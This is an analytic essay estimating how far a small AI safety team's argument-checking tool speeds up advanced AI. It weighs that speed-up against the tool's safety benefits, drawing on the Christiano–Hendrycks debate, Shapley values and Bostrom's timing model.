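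The commenter was right about the bet. For the same reason, anyone who wants the expected delay or the total effect of many similar projects needs the mean. But the mean depends heavily on the least reliable part of the estimate. About 40% of the 88-minute mean comes from the 5% of cases in which an hour on the tool advances the frontier more than an hour of frontier research. If the team is confident that this can't happen and caps relevance at 100%, the mean falls to 69 minutes and the median stays the same. It is better to give both figures and say what would have to be true in the cases that raise the mean.

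### What the product leaves out

The formula covers only the tool's direct help to research. A project can also attract money or people to AI, and these effects are added separately because they could be large even if frontier researchers never use the tool.

Extra investment doesn't need to be very big to matter. If each extra 1% of total AI investment brings AI forward by three days, as Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT implies, then an extra 0.005% would bring it forward by the central case's 21 minutes. That is between $10 million and $24 million on the 2023 totals that Christiano's critic suggested. One venture capital firm could double the effect by funding a start-up because of the team's demonstration, provided the money would not otherwise have gone into AI.

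Recruitment is similar. With an e of 0.4, one person who joins the frontier for a year because of the tool speeds up progress by about 42 minutes, twice as much as the team's own work. If one of the five team members would otherwise have spent the year in frontier research, and nobody took that person's place, the frontier loses 42 minutes and gains 21, so the project delays advanced AI by 21 minutes. An estimate made by multiplying positive numbers can't be negative, so even a very wide range won't include the possibility that the project slows AI down.

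### Do everyone's speed-ups add up?

Applying the same reasoning to everyone can reveal an inflated estimate. If each of the 5,000 people claimed that a year of their work brought AI forward by a day, the claims would add up to nearly 14 years of progress in one year.

The simple share-of-effort method passes this test exactly. It credits each of 1,000 five-person teams with 8.8 hours, for a total of 365 days. With an e of 0.4, each team gets 3.5 hours and the total is 146 days. Part of the remaining 219 days is due to chips. The rest reflects crowding, since removing all the teams would slow the field by more than 1,000 times as much as removing one. Christiano guessed in the same 2023 discussion that capabilities research was less than 30% of everything that brings advanced AI closer. The rest included computation, experience with products and the training of skilled people. If so, the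 speed-ups for all research projects in a year should add up to less than about 110 days.

Christiano's estimate of his own effect also passes this check. If the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, including him, saved an average of 3.3 days each over three years, together they would account for 330 of the 1,095 days, or 30% of the field's progress, which is a large share for a hundred people but not an absurd one.

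The test counts more strongly against the claim that good alignment work advances capabilities ten times as much as deliberate capabilities work. If that were true of all safety researchers and they made up 10% of the field, they would produce more than half of its research progress. If they made up 1%, they would produce about 9%, which is harder to rule out.

Estimates can fail the test without being wrong, because separate counterfactual effects don't have to sum to the combined effect. Suppose two teams publish the same method on the same day, and it puts the field 13 days ahead. If either team hadn't published, the other still would have, so each team's effect is zero. Suppose instead that the 13-day gain needs one team's idea and the other's dataset, and neither is any use alone. Each team's effect is then 13 days, and the sum is 26. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*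 argues that this only seems paradoxical, because the effect of everyone acting together is a different quantity from the sum of their separate effects.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers a measure from game theory in which the contributors' shares always add up to the total. The Shapley value averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. In both examples above, each team gets 6.5 days. In one of Sempere's cases, ten people each replicate and release OpenAI's GPT-2, and the first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the blame.

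That seems a fair way to share responsibility, but it doesn't tell the team how much sooner AI would arrive because of their tool, which was the colleague's question. The result also depends on how the contributors are grouped. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that help a government vaccinate more people. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if the government counts as ten departments that are all necessary. A team's share of AI progress would likewise depend on whether OpenAI counts as one contributor or several thousand.

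Conjecture objects to this style of reasoning because if every alignment researcher dismissed their own effect as too small to matter, the effects would quickly add up. They do add up, since a hundred teams like this one, with 500 people in all, would bring AI forward by 35 hours a year in the central case, or about two weeks over ten years if none of the lead faded. The adding-up check limits the total to the progress that actually happened, which answers the part of the objection about small effects that might hide an enormous total. It doesn't show that the total is harmless. If the relevance of all hundred teams were 100%, they would bring AI forward by two weeks every year, and that figure would pass the check too. The check also doesn't settle whether a team should feel responsible for its own 21 minutes or for its part in the combined effect.

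Philosophers have disagreed about that last question. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) called it a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together. Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that knowing the total effect of a set of acts gives no easy way to assign responsibility for each one. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, Parfit decided that he had been mistaken and that we never need to appeal to these joint effects. The choice makes little practical difference for speed-ups that simply add, since a hundred teams that each take their own 21 minutes seriously will together have accounted for all 35 hours. It matters more when several teams duplicate one another or when each is necessary.

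### Reporting an estimate

The US Environmental Protection Agency also multiplies several uncertain inputs when it estimates exposure to chemicals. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) is about simulations that draw random values for each input, but much of its advice applies to a calculation on one sheet of paper. It recommends starting simply, because a full analysis of the uncertainty may be unnecessary if a deliberately cautious estimate is clearly below the level of concern. A team that wouldn't worry about 1.5 days can therefore stop at the high case, once it has considered investment and recruitment.

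The report should give the formula and every input, and identify which inputs come from data and which are guesses. A reader who disagrees about relevance can then change that input and get a new answer. The EPA asks analysts to test suspected links between inputs and to show where a single best estimate falls within the range. For instance, the central case of 21 minutes is at about the 57th percentile of the three-factor estimate.

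The EPA distinguishes variability, meaning real differences between cases, from uncertainty, meaning lack of knowledge. A relevance range of 1% to 100% could mean that reasoning tools differ this much from one another, or that the team doesn't know where its own tool falls in that range. The team has reason to investigate its tool's relevance only in the second case.

Each denominator should have a date and a definition. For "a field of 5,000", the report should specify whether the count includes engineers, contractors and AI agents. It should also give the year, because a headcount that doubles annually soon makes the estimate obsolete, and specify the level of AI whose arrival it is estimating. One significant figure is enough for the result, since "21.02 minutes" would overstate its precision.

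The team of five might write that their year of work will probably bring highly capable AI forward by about 3 minutes, with a 90% range from 4 seconds to an hour and a mean of 18 minutes. They would add that they counted 5,000 people at the frontier in 2026, assumed that an hour on the tool is worth a tenth of an hour of frontier work, and relied mostly on judgement. They would also note that they left out investment and recruitment, and that persuading even one person to spend a year on frontier research, or to leave it, could matter more than everything they counted.

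## How is a speed-up weighed against what the project achieves?

The team of five expects its tool to bring advanced AI forward by about 3 minutes, or 18 minutes on average once it allows for unlikely cases with large effects. The team can't settle its argument with the colleague using this estimate alone, because even a month wouldn't matter if delaying AI had no value, while 3 minutes would be a reason not to build a tool that did nothing useful.

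### Christiano's rule and Hendrycks's

Christiano suggested a way to combine the two sides in early 2023, in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*:

net value = safety progress − X × speed-up

X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of speed-up. Christiano gave no value for X, but he thought the question should be quantitative. He complained that he had not seen reasonable rough calculations from people who wanted safety researchers to worry about advancing capabilities.

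He was arguing with Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who wanted his colleagues to aim for work that leaves general capabilities unchanged, meaning broad abilities such as prediction, reasoning and planning that help with almost any task. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend measuring how much a method improves both safety and something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. For example, more accurate models are usually better at detecting unusual inputs. A method that improves this detection only by making the model more accurate doesn't make it safer than it would have become anyway.

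Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving the ratio of safety to capabilities or, more cautiously, avoiding gains in general capabilities altogether. Christiano objected to the ratio by comparing a project that produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with one that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The first has the better ratio, but under Christiano's rule the second is better whenever X is below 9.

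Hendrycks's best argument is that companies have large incentives to make models more capable, and researchers who are allowed to trade safety against capabilities can rationalize almost anything. So he thought the ratio was a poor guide to decisions, even if it is the right measure of success. A simple rule is also easier for many researchers to follow. He blamed an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, an earlier set of OpenAI models trained with RLHF, for making ChatGPT arrive far sooner and drawing billions of dollars into AI.

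Christiano's best argument is that the rule would exclude too much useful work. Companies can't use AI for many purposes because it is unreliable or confidently states falsehoods. Fixing either problem makes AI more valuable, so most safety work on problems that exist today has some commercial side effect. Hendrycks answered that commercial value is different from general capability and speeds up AI much less. He added that anyone who worried about every indirect effect would have to stop discussing AI's dangers, since that also attracts attention and investment. But here Hendrycks accepts a small harm for a larger benefit, which is close to what Christiano was asking for.

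Christiano conceded in turn that researchers should not build larger models early just to study their dangers, because the speed-up would be bigger and they could do most of that research later, once somebody else had built the models.

I think Hendrycks's rule is most useful where a mistake in the calculation would be serious. If the team has underestimated its effect tenfold, the true speed-up is 3 hours. The same mistake in Christiano's estimate for the release of ChatGPT would mean a true speed-up of 10 to 40 weeks rather than one to four.

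The rule is also hard to apply to the team's tool. The tool doesn't change how anyone trains a model, so a test of image recognition would show no side effect. Yet Hendrycks warned that a system extremely good at finding the truth would be a general research assistant, which companies would probably use to improve AI. He divided truthfulness into accuracy, which he counted as a capability, and two safety goals: honesty and giving the right level of confidence. On his view, the team should put more effort into showing users how much to trust an answer than into getting more answers right.

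### Would secrecy do more good?

Greenblatt's 2024 argument against keeping safety research private is rare in giving numbers for both sides. Greenblatt argues that moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would add less than 10% to the effort on capabilities. If nobody published safety research, and this slowed the research by 50%, the loss to safety would be much larger than that gain to capabilities.

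Suppose AI would arrive in ten years if safety researchers kept all their work secret. If publishing makes progress 10% faster throughout, AI arrives in 9.1 years, and researchers who publish have done 9.1 years' worth of safety work by then. If secrecy halves the pace of their research, those who keep everything secret do only five years' worth in the full ten years.

The 50% is an assumption, but publishing is still better as long as secrecy slows safety research by more than about 9%. Even that threshold is too high, because publishing safety research advances capabilities much less than working on capabilities full time. If safety researchers contribute a tenth as much to capabilities by accident as they would on purpose, and the overall elasticity is 0.3, then AI progress is only 0.3% faster, and publishing is better if secrecy slows safety research by more than 0.3%.

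The argument depends more on the assumption that the two groups are equally able. If safety researchers were ten times as good at advancing capabilities, moving them all to that work would double the effort. AI might then arrive in five years, and the two policies would be equally good. Greenblatt's comparison also treats safety research as the only good use of extra time, though governments may need time to prepare too.

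It also compares publishing everything with publishing nothing. Someone could accept every number and still withhold one paper in a hundred because it would be unusually useful to frontier developers, and safety research would lose very little.

### Peripheral tools and research tools

Forethought expects a peripheral tool, such as negotiation software, to hasten or delay AI's arrival very little, if at all. The tool's developers can therefore mostly ignore the speed-up and ask whether the tool is useful.

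Judging a tool that automates research requires comparing the benefit of having it sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody built it and AI arrived later as a result. Forethought points out that however much someone dislikes a speed-up, some tools will be worth it, and that the loss from going without them will grow as AI applications shape more of what happens in the world.

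The team's tool is peripheral if civil servants use it to check policy arguments, but not if frontier researchers use it to plan experiments.

We can compare the team's speed-up with the benefit of its tool by measuring both in hours of safety research. Suppose there are 500 safety researchers, each working 1,800 hours a year. If AI arrives 18 minutes sooner, they lose about 31 hours of work in total. The tool makes up for this if it saves each of them less than 4 minutes. If the speed-up is one hour, the top of the team's 90% range, the tool would have to save each of them about 12 minutes.

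The team's own time counts against the project much more than the speed-up does. Building the tool takes the team of five 9,000 hours. If they would otherwise have done safety research of average quality, the tool has to save about 9,000 hours to match that, nearly 300 times what it has to save to offset the speed-up. So the colleague would have a stronger objection if they asked whether the tool was the best use of the team's year.

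### Discounting both sides

The 31 hours is too low because it discounts the speed-up but not the time saved in safety research. The team's estimate of its speed-up includes discounts for crowding, for the fading of early gains and for work that others would have done, and the same three effects apply to the time saved. With the central values used for the speed-up (0.4, 0.3 and 0.5), each hour saved counts for only 0.06 hours, so the tool has to save about 510 hours. That is roughly an hour for each safety researcher, which is still a low bar for a tool they actually use.

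Discounting only the harm can make a bad project look good. Suppose a project does 10 units of good and 15 of harm, and there is an 80% chance that somebody else would have done the same thing. Discounting both sides gives 2 units of good and 3 of harm, so the project is still harmful on balance, because an equal discount shrinks the net total without changing its sign. Discounting only the harm gives 10 units of good and 3 of harm, which makes the project look beneficial.

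The benefit and the harm can reasonably be discounted differently if they come from different parts of the work. For example, frontier developers might find the team's training method within three months, while nobody else would build its tool for checking arguments for years. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that general capabilities are clearly not neglected, whereas many safety problems are. They expect neglect where markets undervalue the results or where the problem is rare but catastrophic. If nobody else would build the team's tool, its benefit needs no replaceability discount, and the break-even falls from an hour per safety researcher to about half an hour.

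A project's harm can also outlast its benefit. If a company would soon have released a similar tool anyway, the team's tool provides a benefit only until then. But if the team's demonstration persuaded an investor to fund a new AI company, the harm from that could last much longer.

### What is a day's delay worth?

All of this assumes that it is better for advanced AI to arrive later, which many people dispute. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Waiting makes the surgery safer, but some patients die before it happens. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them.

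Bostrom's basic model counts only people alive today. They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it goes well. If p is the chance that launching it now would kill everyone, and safety work cuts that chance by 10% a year, then the model implies that a short delay changes each person's life expectancy by this many days for every day of waiting:

1 − 35 × (1 − p) + 147.5 × p

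The 1 is the day itself, the second term is the loss from possibly dying during the wait and missing a much longer life, and the third is the benefit of a safer launch. Delay helps if p is above about 19%.

| Chance that launching now kills everyone | Change in each person's life expectancy from a day's delay | Cut in that chance needed to offset an 18-minute speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 days shorter | None, since the speed-up helps |
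| 20% | 2.5 days longer | 1 in 16 million |
| 50% | 57 days longer | 1 in 700,000 |

The value of p above which delay helps depends heavily on how fast safety improves. It is 69% if the risk falls by 1% a year, and about 3% if the risk halves every year.

The formula also treats every day of safety work as equally useful. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, when researchers can test that system directly. Losing a day of safety work now would therefore matter less than losing one then. His phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means reaching that point quickly and then being ready to pause.

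Much of this depends on counting only people alive today. Some commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to that choice, but one person defended it by pointing out that political debate is nearly all about the living. Bostrom leaves the view that also counts future generations for later work.

That view can reverse the answer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considers only whether humanity survives. If safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, it is worth waiting until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. So somebody who puts that risk at 10% should want a delay under Binder's model and a speed-up under Bostrom's, even with the same estimate of how fast safety is improving.

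Advanced AI might also protect humanity from other dangers. In the model from *Differential technological development*, bringing AI forward by a year lowers the other risks by 0.16 percentage points. A 3.29% relative increase in the risk from AI would cancel out that benefit. If a year of safety work would have cut the risk from AI by a tenth, losing that year raises the risk by 11%, and the speed-up does more harm than good.

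An earlier arrival may not always make AI more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build human-level AI. In the model, giving each company more resources always makes the expected arrival earlier, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market.

In an online argument about pausing AI, people named the reduction in risk that would justify a year's delay. One of them said 0.1 percentage points, or 0.002 if the only harm from waiting was that people would die in the meantime. Another thought common sense implied something closer to a full point, because society spends so much more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. Their disagreement about how much a delay would reduce the risk mattered more than the 500-fold range in these thresholds. The first person thought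 a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk, while the second doubted that any delay would reduce it by more than a tiny amount. If the risk is 20%, halving it over five years removes an average of 2 points a year, which would justify the delay under any of the thresholds.

Another approach is to put a dollar value on a day of delay. One online estimate multiplies a 10% chance of extinction by ten billion people and by $0.50, roughly what an effective charity spends to give somebody an extra day of life. A day's delay is then worth $500 million, and 18 minutes about $6 million. A reader replied that $0.50 is the price of the best charitable opportunities, and that people would pay far more for a day of their own lives.

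Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value that US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If a year's delay lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point, an 18-minute delay would be worth about $1.2 billion to the 340 million people in the United States. A tool that sped up AI by 18 minutes would not justify that cost by saving its users a few million dollars, but it would if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in three million.
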